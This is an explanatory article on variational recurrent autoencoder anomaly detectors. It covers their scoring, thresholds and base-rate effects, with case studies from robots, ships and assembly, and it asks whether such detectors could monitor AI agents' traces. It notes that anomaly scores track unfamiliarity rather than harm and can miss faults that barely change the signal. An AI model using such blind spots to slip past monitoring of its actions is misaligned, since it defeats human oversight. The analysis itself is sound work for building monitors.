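# Variational recurrent autoencoders as anomaly detectors, and whether they can monitor AI agents

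## How the model turns a sequence into an anomaly score

A variational recurrent autoencoder (VRAE) is a neural network that compresses a sequence, such as a stretch of sensor readings or a log of events, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the sequence from them. *Variational Recurrent Auto-Encoders* (Fabius and van Amersfoort, 2014) introduced the design and tested it on video-game music. Engineers later used it to detect anomalies by training it on normal sequences and treating a new sequence as suspect if the network rebuilds it badly or gives it a low probability. *A Quest for Changing-State AGNs* (2026) applies a VRAE to the brightness records of active galaxies to find unusual ones.

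Researchers have tried the VRAE and similar models on robots, ships and servers, and some have recently tried related designs on AI agents. In these agents, a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a file editor. An agent's recorded steps, called its trace, also form a sequence, so the method can in principle be applied to them. Whether the score detects worrying behaviour depends on what it measures.

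The model is trained on normal data because examples of anomalies are scarce. In *Variational Inference for On-line Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Time Series*, Soelch, Bayer and colleagues (2016) studied a robot arm, whose failures are costly and sometimes dangerous to record and too varied to model one by one. They therefore learned a score from normal recordings alone and flagged whatever fell on the wrong side of a threshold. This works only if the training data are clean and cover most of what normally happens, an assumption that Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) state explicitly for home heating systems in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*. If a harmless mode of operation is missing from the training data, the detector will probably flag it. "Anomalous" here means unlike the training data, and the method does not measure harm or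 intent.

### Autoencoders, recurrent networks and the VAE

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input x into a shorter code z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of the input, x̂. Training adjusts the weights of both until x̂ is close to x across the training set. Because z is shorter than x, the network can't simply copy the input and must use regularities in the data to reconstruct it.

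If two sensors always agree in the training data, one number is enough to encode both readings, and a linear autoencoder will in effect keep their average. It reconstructs (3, 3) exactly but turns (3, −3) into (0, 0), and the squared error of 18 reveals the disagreement. However, it also reconstructs (30, 30) exactly, even if no reading in training ever went above 5. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the general expectation that a network trained mostly on normal data will reconstruct normal inputs well and anomalies badly. The expectation about anomalies is an assumption about what the network has learned, and it fails for (30, 30).

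Reconstruction-based detectors for time series usually divide the data into fixed-length windows, reconstruct each window, average the squared error over its time steps, and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still presents the approach this way.

A recurrent network is a natural way to handle the order of the steps. It works through a sequence one element at a time and carries along a hidden state h, a vector that serves as a running summary:

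hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here W, U and b are learned weights, the same at every step, and f is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh. Plain recurrent networks tend to lose information about early steps in long sequences. Most of the detectors instead use an LSTM (long short-term memory) or a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which add learned gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step.

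*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), the source of the "variational" part of the model. A VAE models the data x as generated in two steps. First, an unobserved quantity z, the latent variable, is drawn from a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a standard normal. Then x is drawn from a distribution p(x | z), which the decoder computes from z. Given x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component of z, and these define a distribution q(z | x) over the latent values that could have produced x. To sample z from this distribution, the program draws standard normal noise ε and sets z = μ + σε. This makes z a differentiable function of μ and σ, so gradient-based training can adjust them.

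Ideally one would train the model by maximising its likelihood, the density it gives to the data averaged over all latent values:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

With a neural network as decoder nobody can compute this integral exactly. Kingma and Welling instead maximise a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

log p(x) ≥ ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

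The expectation E is taken over latent values drawn from q(z | x). The first term is large when the decoder, given these values, assigns a high density to the original input, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) lies from the prior and is zero only when the two coincide. It acts as a penalty on any departure from the prior. For a single latent component with a standard normal prior, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). (Fabius and van Amersfoort print the corresponding formula without the ½.) If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, the penalty is zero, but the latent value carries no information about the input. If it outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8, because the distribution is confined to a narrow region away from the prior's centre.

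Training balances the two terms. The KL term keeps the codes of the training data in the region where the prior probability is high, and the reconstruction term keeps them distinct enough for the decoder to reconstruct the input.

### The VRAE, from input to rebuilt sequence

Fabius and van Amersfoort put a recurrent network into each half of a VAE. The encoder starts from a hidden state of zeros, takes in the sequence step by step and updates the state each time. Only the last state, h_end, matters for what follows. Two linear layers turn it into the mean and the log standard deviation of the latent variable:

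μ = A h_end + a,  log σ = B h_end + b

The program then draws a single vector z from this distribution for the whole sequence. Another layer turns z into the starting state of the decoder, a second recurrent network that produces the sequence step by step. At each step, the decoder computes its new state from the previous state and the previous element, and an output layer converts the new state into a prediction of the current element. The decoder receives information from the encoder only through z.

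The original experiment used eight songs, including the themes of Tetris and Super Mario, sampled 20 times a second with a binary value for each of 49 pitches. Fabius and van Amersfoort cut the songs into windows of 50 steps, or two and a half seconds, and trained a VRAE with a two-dimensional latent variable. The model therefore had to compress each window's 2,450 binary values into two numbers. Fragments of some songs occupied their own regions of the latent plane. A second model with 20 latent dimensions could generate music of any length. Fabius and van Amersfoort did no anomaly detection. They estimated that the approach could capture time dependencies of up to about 100 steps, and suggested LSTM units for capturing longer ones.

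Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) took up that suggestion in *Smart Meter Data Anomaly Detection using Variational Recurrent Autoencoders with Attention*. They built an LSTM version for energy data, with windows of 168 steps and only three latent dimensions. They also added attention, a learned weighting that gives the decoder access to all the encoder's hidden states. This gives the decoder a second way to get information about the input without going through z, so it may leave z largely unused. To limit this, they made the attention vectors random variables too, with their own KL penalty, so their model is not a pure VRAE.

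### One latent variable per step

STORN and the VRNN have similar designs but behave differently as detectors. Bayer and Osendorfer (2014) proposed STORN in *Learning Stochastic Recurrent Networks*. It draws a new latent variable zₜ at every time step and feeds it into the recurrent network along with the data. The prior for each zₜ is a standard normal, independent of the others. Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015) proposed the VRNN in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*. *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech* (2022) describes it as "essentially a VAE per timestep". The VRNN computes the mean and standard deviation of the prior for zₜ from the hidden state, so the prior depends on everything earlier in the sequence. On half-second clips of recorded speech, this dependence raised the average lower bound on the log-likelihood from 8,933 to 9,223.

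The ELBO of a VRNN is a sum over time steps, each contributing a reconstruction term and a KL term. A detector can therefore output a score at every step while the sequence is still running. Soelch and colleagues did this with a variant of STORN to catch disturbances of the robot arm as they happened. A VRAE cannot produce a score until the end of its window, because its latent variable depends on the last hidden state, but its bottleneck is much tighter. In a per-step model, the encoder receives xₜ before it sets zₜ, so zₜ can carry enough information about an anomalous value for the decoder to reconstruct it quite well. If that happens, the anomaly shows up mainly in that step's KL term, and a score that omits the KL term may miss it.

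The decoder of a VRNN also depends on the hidden state, which already contains the earlier data, so the network can learn to ignore part or all of the latent variable, according to the speech benchmark. If it ignores all of it, the model becomes an ordinary recurrent network that predicts the next element from the previous ones, and the "reconstruction" error is a prediction error.

### What the decoder puts out

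The decoder of a VAE outputs the parameters of a distribution. For measurements the common choice is a Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each value at each step. (These belong to the decoder and are different from the encoder's μ and σ.) The log-density of an observed value x is then

log p(x | z) = −½ log(2π) − log σ − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

with natural logarithms throughout. Suppose the decoder's mean misses the observed value by 0.1 in one case and by 1.0 in another.

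| Error | Log-density if σ = 0.2 | Log-density if σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | −0.92 |
| 1.0 | −11.81 | −1.42 |

When the decoder's distribution is narrow (σ = 0.2), going from the small error to the large one lowers the log-likelihood by more than 12 units, compared with half a unit when it is wider (σ = 1). *Anomaly Detection of Time Series with Smoothness-Inducing Sequential Variational Auto-Encoder* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two points that are both at distance 1 from the true signal, one in a quiet stretch and one in a noisy stretch. Only the point in the quiet stretch looks like an anomaly, but an error measure that ignores the noise can't distinguish the two.

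The advantage exists only if σ varies. If σ is constant, the log-density is the squared error rescaled and shifted, so both rank inputs in the same order. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) adds that σ also weights the two terms of the ELBO against each other, so training with plain squared error fixes that weight, perhaps unintentionally. Bayer and Osendorfer kept σ at 1 while training STORN on human motion data and searched for a better value afterwards. Ebmeier and colleagues, whose LSTM-based VAE has the layout of a VRAE, let the network predict σ for every feature and time step. When they compared variants, predicting σ produced the improvement on heating systems that the model had not seen in training, although principal component analysis with rescaled errors, a much simpler linear method, stayed competitive on some measures.

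Discrete events need another distribution. For yes-or-no values, like the notes in the music data, the decoder gives the probability that each one is a yes. For an event that can be one of many types, such as a line in a system log or the name of the tool that an agent calls, a categorical decoder gives every type a probability, all adding up to 1, and the log-probability of the type that occurred goes into the score. Squared error would make little sense here, because event type 7 is no closer to type 8 than to type 30. Free text can also be entered as an embedding, a vector placed so that similar texts lie close together, and then the Gaussian or plain squared error can be used again.

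Summed log-probabilities fall as a sequence gets longer, so a long ordinary sequence can score almost as low as a short one with an anomaly. If the decoder gives probability 0.9 to each of 20 events, the log-probabilities sum to −2.1. If one of those events is replaced by a type to which the decoder gave only 0.01, the sum drops to −6.6. An ordinary run of 60 events at 0.9 each comes to −6.3. Dividing by the length corrects for this but can hide a single strange event, which among 200 events moves the average only from −0.105 to −0.128. To score whole recordings, Soelch and colleagues tried a high percentile of the step-wise scores, which keeps a brief disturbance from being averaged away.

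### Four scores that are easy to confuse

Papers on these detectors use at least four quantities as anomaly scores, sometimes under each other's names.

The **reconstruction error** is the distance between the input and its rebuilt version, commonly ‖x − x̂‖². It doesn't require probabilities and works with any autoencoder. The galaxy study uses a version weighted by variance.

The **reconstruction probability** comes from An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, who worked with a plain, non-recurrent VAE. The encoder computes q(z | x), the program draws L latent values from it, the decoder turns each into a mean and a standard deviation, and the score is the average log-density of the original input:

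(1/L) Σ log p(x | zₗ)

This is an estimate of the first term of the ELBO, and a low value marks an anomaly. (One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, but the algorithm printed below it applies it correctly. The algorithm also averages densities, while the formula in the text averages their logarithms.) Dai and colleagues apply the same procedure to their recurrent model. Ebmeier and colleagues use only a single reconstruction.

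The name "reconstruction probability" is slightly misleading, because the decoder gives a probability only for discrete events. For measurements it gives a density, which can exceed 1. In the table above, for example, a log-density of 0.57 corresponds to a density of about 1.8. Densities also depend on the units, so switching from metres to centimetres lowers the log-density of every value by 4.6. An and Cho's argument that thresholds become more objective because 1% is always 1%, whatever the data, is therefore fair only for discrete events.

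The **negative ELBO** adds the KL divergence to the negative of the reconstruction probability, so it also rises when the encoder's distribution over the latent variable is far from the prior. The **negative log-likelihood** is −log p(x), where p(x) is the average of p(x | z) over all latent values, weighted by the prior. It can only be estimated. Bayer and Osendorfer estimated the log-likelihood by importance sampling. They drew latent values from the encoder, multiplied each density p(x | z) by p(z) / q(z | x) to correct for sampling from the encoder instead of the prior, averaged the results, and took the logarithm.

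A small example shows how much the reconstruction probability and the negative log-likelihood can differ. Suppose z is a single number with a standard normal prior, and x is z plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. Every quantity in this model has an exact formula, including the best possible encoder. The input x = 0 is typical, while x = 5 is almost five standard deviations from the mean. Yet for x = 5 the encoder puts the latent variable near 4.81, and the decoder rebuilds x as 4.81, an error of only 0.19. Between the first input and the second, the reconstruction probability falls only from 0.21 to −0.25, while the negative log-likelihood rises from 0.94 to 12.96, with nearly all of the rise coming from the KL term. As with the pair (30, 30), the reconstruction score measures how well the decoder can account for the input from the latent value the encoder assigns to it, but not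 how unusual that latent value is.

*Anomaly Detection for imbalanced datasets with Deep Generative Models* (2018) objects to the reconstruction term because it does not estimate p(x), and instead uses the whole ELBO with 100 latent draws per image. Li and colleagues treat the reconstruction probability as p(x), but it averages over the encoder's distribution for the particular input, while p(x) averages over the prior.

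In the miniature model the negative ELBO equals the negative log-likelihood because the encoder is perfect. In general the negative ELBO is larger, by the KL divergence between q(z | x) and the true distribution of z given x. (The KL term inside the ELBO instead compares q with the prior.) The gap can be sizeable. For the VRNN on speech, Chung and colleagues report an average lower bound of 9,223 and an estimated log-likelihood of about 9,516. A constant gap would not harm a detector, but the gap may vary between inputs, and an encoder trained on normal data may well fit worst on anomalies. In the robot experiment, the lower bound still worked well, and it takes less computation than a sampled estimate of the likelihood. Soelch and colleagues classified 98.4% of 254 test recordings correctly with the bound and 97.2% with the sampled estimate, a difference of three recordings.

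A more fully probabilistic score does not always detect anomalies better. *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (2018) splits the negative ELBO of a Gaussian VAE into the KL term, a term that grows with log σ, and the squared error divided by the variance. The second term does not depend on the error, so it makes inputs that are variable by nature look more anomalous than simple ones. For example, an input exactly one standard deviation from its reconstruction gets a log-density of 0.19 if σ is 0.2 and −1.42 if σ is 1, although both errors are equally ordinary. The paper therefore keeps the ELBO for training but scores with the third term only. Models also sometimes give unfamiliar data a higher full likelihood than the data they trained on, though Ebmeier and colleagues argue that this problem does not carry over directly to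 their reconstruction score.

Some VRAE-based detectors use none of the four. In *Anomaly Detection of Wind Turbine Time Series using Variational Recurrent Autoencoders*, Preciado-Grijalva and Iza-Teran (2021) trained a VRAE on simulated turbines, about half of them with ice on the blades, and ran a clustering algorithm on the latent vectors. The clusters matched the true condition in up to 96% of cases. Because the training data included many iced blades, the result is little evidence of how well the method detects anomalies absent from training.

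### Thresholds and error rates

The detector raises an alarm when a sequence's score exceeds a threshold. The standard way to set the threshold is to hold back some normal sequences from training, score them, and choose a value that few of them exceed. If ten of 1,000 held-back sequences exceed it, about 1% of future normal sequences should raise an alarm, provided they resemble the held-back ones. Even then, because of sampling error, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5% and 1.8%. Some detectors vary the threshold with the situation instead of using a single one for all situations.

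An operator can use normal data to set the rate of false alarms, but not to estimate how many anomalies the detector will catch. Many published results depend on thresholds chosen using labelled anomalies. Soelch and colleagues chose theirs on recordings that included some, and Li and colleagues report the best F1 score that any threshold could reach, which can only be found with labels. An operator without labelled anomalies should expect somewhat worse results.

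The choice of threshold affects four standard measures of a detector's performance. **Recall** is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the **false-positive rate** is the share of normal cases that it flags. **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are anomalous. The **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

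The **AUROC** is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It can also fall below 0.5. When An and Cho trained a VAE on handwritten digits with all the 1s left out and treated the 1s as anomalies, the AUROC was 0.136. The VAE rebuilt a single vertical stroke better than most of the digits it had trained on, presumably because other digits contain such strokes.

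Neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on how common anomalies are. Precision does, through the base rate, the share of all monitored cases that are anomalous:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Dai and colleagues report a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.93 on synthetic data in which a fifth of the points were anomalous. If the test portion had the same mix, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. If the same detector were used where one case in a thousand is anomalous, its recall and false-positive rate would stay the same, but its precision would fall to 7%, meaning that about 13 of every 14 alarms would be false. Its F1 score would fall from 0.94 to 0.13.

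For rare anomalies, many researchers prefer the area under the precision–recall curve. Li and colleagues compared two scores, the reconstruction probability and the reconstruction error, computed from one trained per-step model related to the VRNN. They used five datasets in which between 0.3% and 1.6% of points were anomalous. The reconstruction probability had the larger precision–recall area on all five, for instance 0.774 to 0.521 on one set of synthetic series. On another dataset, the reconstruction error had the higher AUROC, 0.989 to 0.981, even though its precision–recall area was smaller, 0.731 to 0.817.

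An and Cho's results on network intrusions show the same divergence more severely. One class of attack, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights, had 520 examples among almost five million records. Their VAE reached a high AUROC of 0.921 on this class, but the paper reports an area under the precision–recall curve of only 0.0096. That is probably a typo for 0.096, because the F1 score of 0.347 printed beside it would be impossible with an area as small as 0.0096. Either figure beats a random ranking, which would score about 0.0005, but an analyst who wanted to catch most of the attacks would still get far more false alarms than real ones.

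## Robots and ships: normal behaviour that depends on the situation

Detectors of this kind have had some of their best results on moving machines. Whether a reading from such a machine is normal usually depends on the situation. As Soelch and colleagues point out, a joint torque that is ordinary in one position of a robot arm can be a sign of trouble in another. Much of the work in the experiments below went into making the detector account for the situation, either in the model or in the threshold.

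### A robot arm that people hit

Soelch and colleagues recorded the positions of a Baxter robot arm's seven joints 15 times a second. In each normal run, the arm moved for 30 seconds through a random sequence of waypoints from a pool of ten, to simulate pick-and-place work, and then returned to its starting position. They recorded 1,008 normal runs and 300 anomalous ones, in which a person hit the arm at randomly timed commands.

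In their variant of STORN, a separate recurrent network computes the prior from the earlier latent values, so the prior can change during a movement. They trained the model on 640 normal recordings and used 160 more to choose between versions of it. The remaining 508 recordings included both normal and disturbed ones. They used half of these to set the thresholds and the other half to test the model.

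The test half contained 145 disturbed and 109 normal recordings. The detector caught 141 of the disturbed recordings and raised no false alarms when it used the lower bound as its score. With the three other scores, it caught between 140 and 142 and raised one to three false alarms. One of these three scores, a high percentile of the gap between the model's prediction for the next time step and what the arm then did, caught 142 with two false alarms. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the lower bound to a prediction error.

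The test was also fairly easy, because the only anomalies were blows to the arm, which are large disturbances. The detector raised no false alarms on 109 normal recordings, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be far too high for a robot that rarely fails. Soelch and colleagues did not compare their detector with any other method, saying that no comparable algorithm existed.

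They also wanted to detect disturbances as they happened, but they show only an example of this and give no error rates. Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew exactly when each disturbance began. One set of labels marked the four seconds after each command to allow for human reaction time, so it was too loose. The other set relied on unusual torque, which the model never received as input, and missed subtle disturbances.

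### Feeding a person, stage by stage

A robot that feeds someone goes through distinct stages, and its normal sensor readings change with them. Force on the spoon is normal when the spoon touches the mouth but not while it is moving through the air. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, accounted for these changes in two parts of their detector.

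This is again a per-step variational recurrent model, with LSTMs as encoder and decoder, a three-dimensional latent variable and a Gaussian output for every signal. The network was trained to reconstruct clean signals from noisy inputs so that it could not simply learn to copy.

Their first change concerns the prior. Instead of a standard normal with its centre fixed at zero, they used one whose centre μₚ moves in a straight line from a starting value to a final value as the task progresses. For each latent component the KL penalty becomes

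½(σ² + (μ − μₚ)² − 1 − log σ²)

If the prior's centre has reached 1, the KL penalty is 0 for an encoder output of μ = 1 and σ = 1, and 0.5 for μ = 0 and σ = 1. Training therefore pushes the latent variable to follow the progress of the task. The moving prior is used only during training. The score at each step is the negative log-density that the decoder gives to the current readings, without a KL term.

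The second change is a threshold that depends on the estimated state of the task. Even in normal runs the decoder rebuilds some stages worse than others. Park and colleagues ran held-back normal runs through the trained model, collected the latent value and the score at every step, and fitted a regression that predicts the score from the latent value. The detector raises an alarm when

score > predicted score + c

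where c is a constant that sets the sensitivity. Suppose normal runs score around −30 while the spoon crosses the air and around −5 while it is at the mouth. With a margin of 10, a fixed threshold has to sit at 5, and a disturbance in the air that lifts the score from −30 to −10 goes unnoticed. The state-based threshold in the air is −20, so the same disturbance sets off the alarm. One risk in this design is that the state estimate comes from the same signals as the score. If an anomaly moves the latent variable to a region where normal runs also score high, the threshold rises too.

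The paper reports 1,555 feeding runs with 24 able-bodied participants, but 1,203 of these, all normal, served only to pre-train the network. The evaluation used the other 352 runs, 160 of them anomalous, with eight participants. All 352 used yogurt and a silicone spoon, while the pre-training runs covered more foods and utensils. The robot recorded 17 signals: sound energy, three components of force on the spoon, seven joint torques, and the positions of the spoon and the mouth in three dimensions each. The 12 types of anomaly included a collision with the spoon, aggressive eating, a hidden face, a noise in the room and a frozen system. Participants produced many of the anomalies on instruction.

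Park and colleagues trained their detector on data from seven participants and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each participant. With all 17 signals, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.871. An LSTM autoencoder without the variational part reached 0.808, a plain autoencoder 0.801, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, 0.738. With four hand-designed features in place of the raw signals, the detector's AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.812 for the group's earlier detector, a hidden Markov model.

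The new model may have outperformed the other two autoencoders partly because it carried its hidden state through the whole run, while they worked on windows of three time steps, or 0.15 seconds. The benefit of the raw signals is also less clear than the paper suggests. They improved on the four features by 0.015, not by the 0.064 stated in the introduction, which is the margin over the LSTM autoencoder. The 17-signal version also had extra pre-training data, which may explain some of the improvement. The evidence for the state-based threshold is stronger, because it caught more anomalies than a fixed threshold applied to the same model at the same false-positive rate.

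Azzalini, Bonali and Amigoni, in *A Minimally Supervised Approach Based on Variational Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection*, tested this detector against their own on longer robot logs. Theirs is laid out like a VRAE, with convolutional layers around the recurrent ones. They trained it on copies of each run cut off after 10, 20, 30 or more steps and padded with zeros, so that it could judge a run before the end. Unfinished runs then get their own latent vectors, and runs at the same stage end up near each other. The detector uses these latent vectors, not reconstruction, to find anomalies. It groups the vectors of each stage into clusters, treats a cluster as normal if it contains a run that a person has labelled normal, and raises an alarm if a new run lies near none of the normal clusters.

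They used logs from a patrolling robot and a home-assistance robot, and simulated runs based on a real water drone. On the patrolling robot, their detector wrongly flagged 6.5% of the time steps before an anomaly began, against 19.1% for Park and colleagues' model, and raised the alarm after 3.1 seconds on average instead of 4.9. On the water drone, neither raised any false alarms, but their own detector was about three seconds faster. However, their training data included unlabelled anomalies, so the comparison provides little evidence about kinds of fault that were absent from training.

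The water drone also shows the drawback of a fixed threshold. Its motor currents spike at every turn, and an LSTM autoencoder without a state-based threshold reconstructed these spikes badly even in normal runs. It flagged 10.7% of the time steps before an anomaly. When Azzalini and colleagues trained their own network on windows of ten steps, it had too little memory to track the drone's position within the task, and it mapped the first and second upward legs of the route to the same part of the latent space.

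### Ships and the places they pass

At sea, normal behaviour depends mostly on where the ship is. Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), designed to prevent collisions. Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2019), in *GeoTrackNet*, trained a VRNN on AIS messages from the waters around Ushant, off the western tip of Brittany. They had more than 4.2 million messages from January to March 2017 and about as many from July to September. They resampled each track to one message every ten minutes and split long voyages into tracks of four to 24 hours.

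The ship-tracking network takes latitude, longitude, speed and course as bins instead of plain numbers, with positions accurate to 0.01 degrees, roughly a kilometre. The bins are meant to handle places where a shipping lane forks. If half of all ships turn left and half turn right, a Gaussian decoder will tend to put its mean between the two branches, so a ship that went straight on would get the highest probability. With bins, the decoder can give high probability to both branches and almost none to the gap between them. A version without the bins missed a double U-turn that the full model detected.

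The trained model gives each report an estimated log-probability, given the earlier part of the track. When Nguyen and colleagues flagged tracks whose total fell below a threshold, every flagged track lay in a region where the model gave low probabilities to nearly all ships. Along the main lanes, cargo ships and tankers behave alike and the model predicts them well. Elsewhere there are too few ships to learn from, or their movements are too varied, so a low probability may only mean that the model fits badly. A ship that behaves oddly in a busy lane can get a higher total than an ordinary ship in one of these other areas.

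They therefore compared each report only with others from the same place. They divided the sea into small cells and used ten days of held-back traffic to estimate the distribution of log-probabilities in each cell. A report counts as unusual if its log-probability falls in the lowest tenth for its cell. This is similar to the feeding robot's state-based threshold, but it depends on the map cell instead of the stage of the task.

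By construction, one ordinary report in ten is unusual in this sense, so a single one means nothing. The "a contrario" test assumes that the ship is behaving normally and asks how often chance would then produce a stretch of track with so many unusual reports. If each report is unusual with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others, the probability of at least k unusual reports among n is

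B(n, k, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reports out of n. A track of T reports contains T(T + 1)/2 possible stretches, and each of them is another opportunity for a coincidence. The test therefore multiplies the two to get the expected number of false alarms:

NFA = T(T + 1)/2 × B(n, k, p)

The method flags the whole track if this number is below a chosen value ε for any stretch. A 24-hour track has 144 reports and so 10,440 stretches. Six unusual reports in a two-hour stretch of 12 give an NFA of about 5.7, so chance alone would produce several such stretches in a track of this length. Ten out of 12 give an NFA of about 0.00006, so chance alone would very rarely produce even one.

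The weak point is the assumption of independence. A ship that is off the usual route now will probably still be off it in ten minutes, and *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Movement Data* (2025) notes that successive AIS records from one vessel are strongly correlated. Unusual reports therefore cluster more often than the formula predicts, and ε isn't a literal false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues began with a high ε and lowered it to remove false positives while keeping the true detections, which requires somebody to judge the detections first.

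As with the robots, a longer memory helps. One cargo ship left port, sailed out to sea and came back. Each part of the voyage was normal, so the detector missed the unusual trip when tracks were limited to eight hours, but it caught it when the limit was 16 or 24 hours.

Normal behaviour also changes with the season. For cargo ships and tankers, a model trained on winter data gave nearly the same average log-likelihood in March 2017 (−5.83) as in September (−5.93). With all vessel types included, the average fell from −6.53 in March to −7.43 in September, mainly because fishing boats work differently in summer, and recovered to −6.76 by the following March. A model trained only on winter data would therefore raise false alarms about fishing boats in summer.

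### Checking the ship alarms

Nguyen and colleagues had no labelled anomalies, so they showed the flagged tracks to AIS experts. Of 25 cargo and tanker tracks flagged in the last days of March 2017, the experts called one a false alarm. That track lay beyond the shore station's range, where training data were sparse, and a model also trained on satellite data did not flag it. The precision is good, though the way they chose ε makes it look slightly better than it is. Recall is unknown because nobody checked the unflagged tracks for anomalies.

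The definition of "false alarm" was also generous. In a follow-up paper, *Detection of Abnormal Vessel Behaviours from AIS data using GeoTrackNet* (Nguyen, Simonin and colleagues, 2020), the experts used port records, weather data and ship logs to work out why particular ships had stood out. The cargo ship that returned to port had just come out of repair in Brest and was probably on a test trip. Others had slowed down in a headwind of about 30 knots. Some paused near the entrance to the English Channel, most likely to stop their engines and change fuel before entering a zone with stricter emission rules. The experts still thought these tracks worth reporting, and an engine that failed to restart would be dangerous. But the tracks were unusual without being suspicious, and the experts needed information that the model didn't have to establish that.

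In the same study, GeoTrackNet failed to report ships that crossed the traffic lanes off Ushant and entered the zone separating the two directions of traffic. Few ships go there, and the detector needs enough traffic in a cell to estimate what is usual in it. A simple rule that checks positions against the forbidden zone catches these ships easily, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend using such a rule alongside GeoTrackNet.

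Olesen, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) object in *A Contextually Supported Abnormality Detector for Maritime Trajectories* that judging a detector by the examples it flags ignores the anomalies it misses, which may matter more to a navy or coastguard. They labelled ship tracks from Danish waters by hand, covering a day with a collision, the search and rescue that followed, and commercial ships that changed course. On these data, a clustering method with no neural network reached an AUROC of 0.79, about the same as deep networks. Operators who saw the VRNN approach also complained that it did not explain its alarms, whereas clustering can at least show the nearest normal tracks.

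In *Maritime Anomaly Detection*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University, Nielsen (2025) measured how many anomalies GeoTrackNet misses, which the original study could not do. He trained the model on Danish traffic and tested it on 521 labelled tracks, 25 of them anomalous. With ε between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹¹, most of the anomalous tracks passed as normal. A much looser ε caught more of them but also flagged more normal ships. This is weak evidence against the method, since Nielsen stopped training before the model had converged and all 25 anomalies come from a single collision. Even so, it is a reason not to infer from the original study's 24 good alarms out of 25 that the detector finds most anomalies.

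The lack of labelled data remains the main obstacle. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Movement Data* reports no known labelled benchmark, although the Danish tracks were already public, so it compares one model's alarms with another's. In *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026) instead created anomalies by distorting real tracks from the Baltic. Their supervised classifier, which is not an autoencoder, reached an AUROC of 0.837. That figure measures how well it recognises the kinds of distortion they devised.

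### Faults that barely change the signal

The robot and ship experiments share some conditions that favour anomaly detection. Each model receives between four and 17 continuously varying quantities, and physics limits how much they can change from one reading to the next. The movements are also repetitive, because the arm visits the same ten waypoints, the spoon travels to a mouth, and most large ships keep to a few lanes. An AI agent, by contrast, may get a different task every time. Finally, the anomalies directly change the recorded quantities, as when a blow moves the robot's joints or a U-turn changes the positions a ship reports.

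Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, show what happens when that last condition fails. They trained a VAE on short windows of force, position and velocity data from three industrial tasks, then tested it on 14 kinds of fault. Unlike the models above, this VAE has no recurrent layers.

| Task | AUROC above 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Near or below 0.5 |
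| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plugging in a cable | person pushes the arm (1.00), missing plug (0.99), misaligned plug (0.98), wrong connector (0.98) | displaced workpiece (0.78) | |
| Driving a screw | missed hole (0.97), blocked hole (0.96) | hole without thread (0.84) | missing screw (0.52) |
| Polishing | person pushes the arm (0.93) | rigid obstacle (0.71) | displaced part (0.37), rough surface (0.27), wrong sandpaper (0.14) |

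The pushes that resemble Soelch and colleagues' anomalies are again easy to catch. A missing screw, which makes the operation pointless, is almost invisible in these signals. Grambow and colleagues explain the polishing results by the large variation in force during normal polishing, which hides the small changes that the faults cause. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5 but hardly one of 0.14. For the AUROC to be that low, the VAE must have rebuilt the runs with the wrong sandpaper better than the normal ones, much as An and Cho's VAE did with the digit 1.

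Choosing a good threshold was hard even where the scores separated faults from normal runs well. Grambow and colleagues set the limit for each signal at the largest error seen in held-back normal runs. When a person pushed the arm in the cable task, the AUROC was nearly perfect, but this limit gave an F1 score of only 0.54. A threshold tuned on recordings of that fault gave 0.99. In live use, small differences in the robot's starting position set off false alarms. Grambow and colleagues suggest varying the threshold with the stage of the task, as Park and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier, because forces vary more during contact than in free movement. Giving the model more context also helped. For the displaced workpiece, windows of 500 readings gave an AUROC of 0.78, while windows of 50 or 100 stayed below 0.4.

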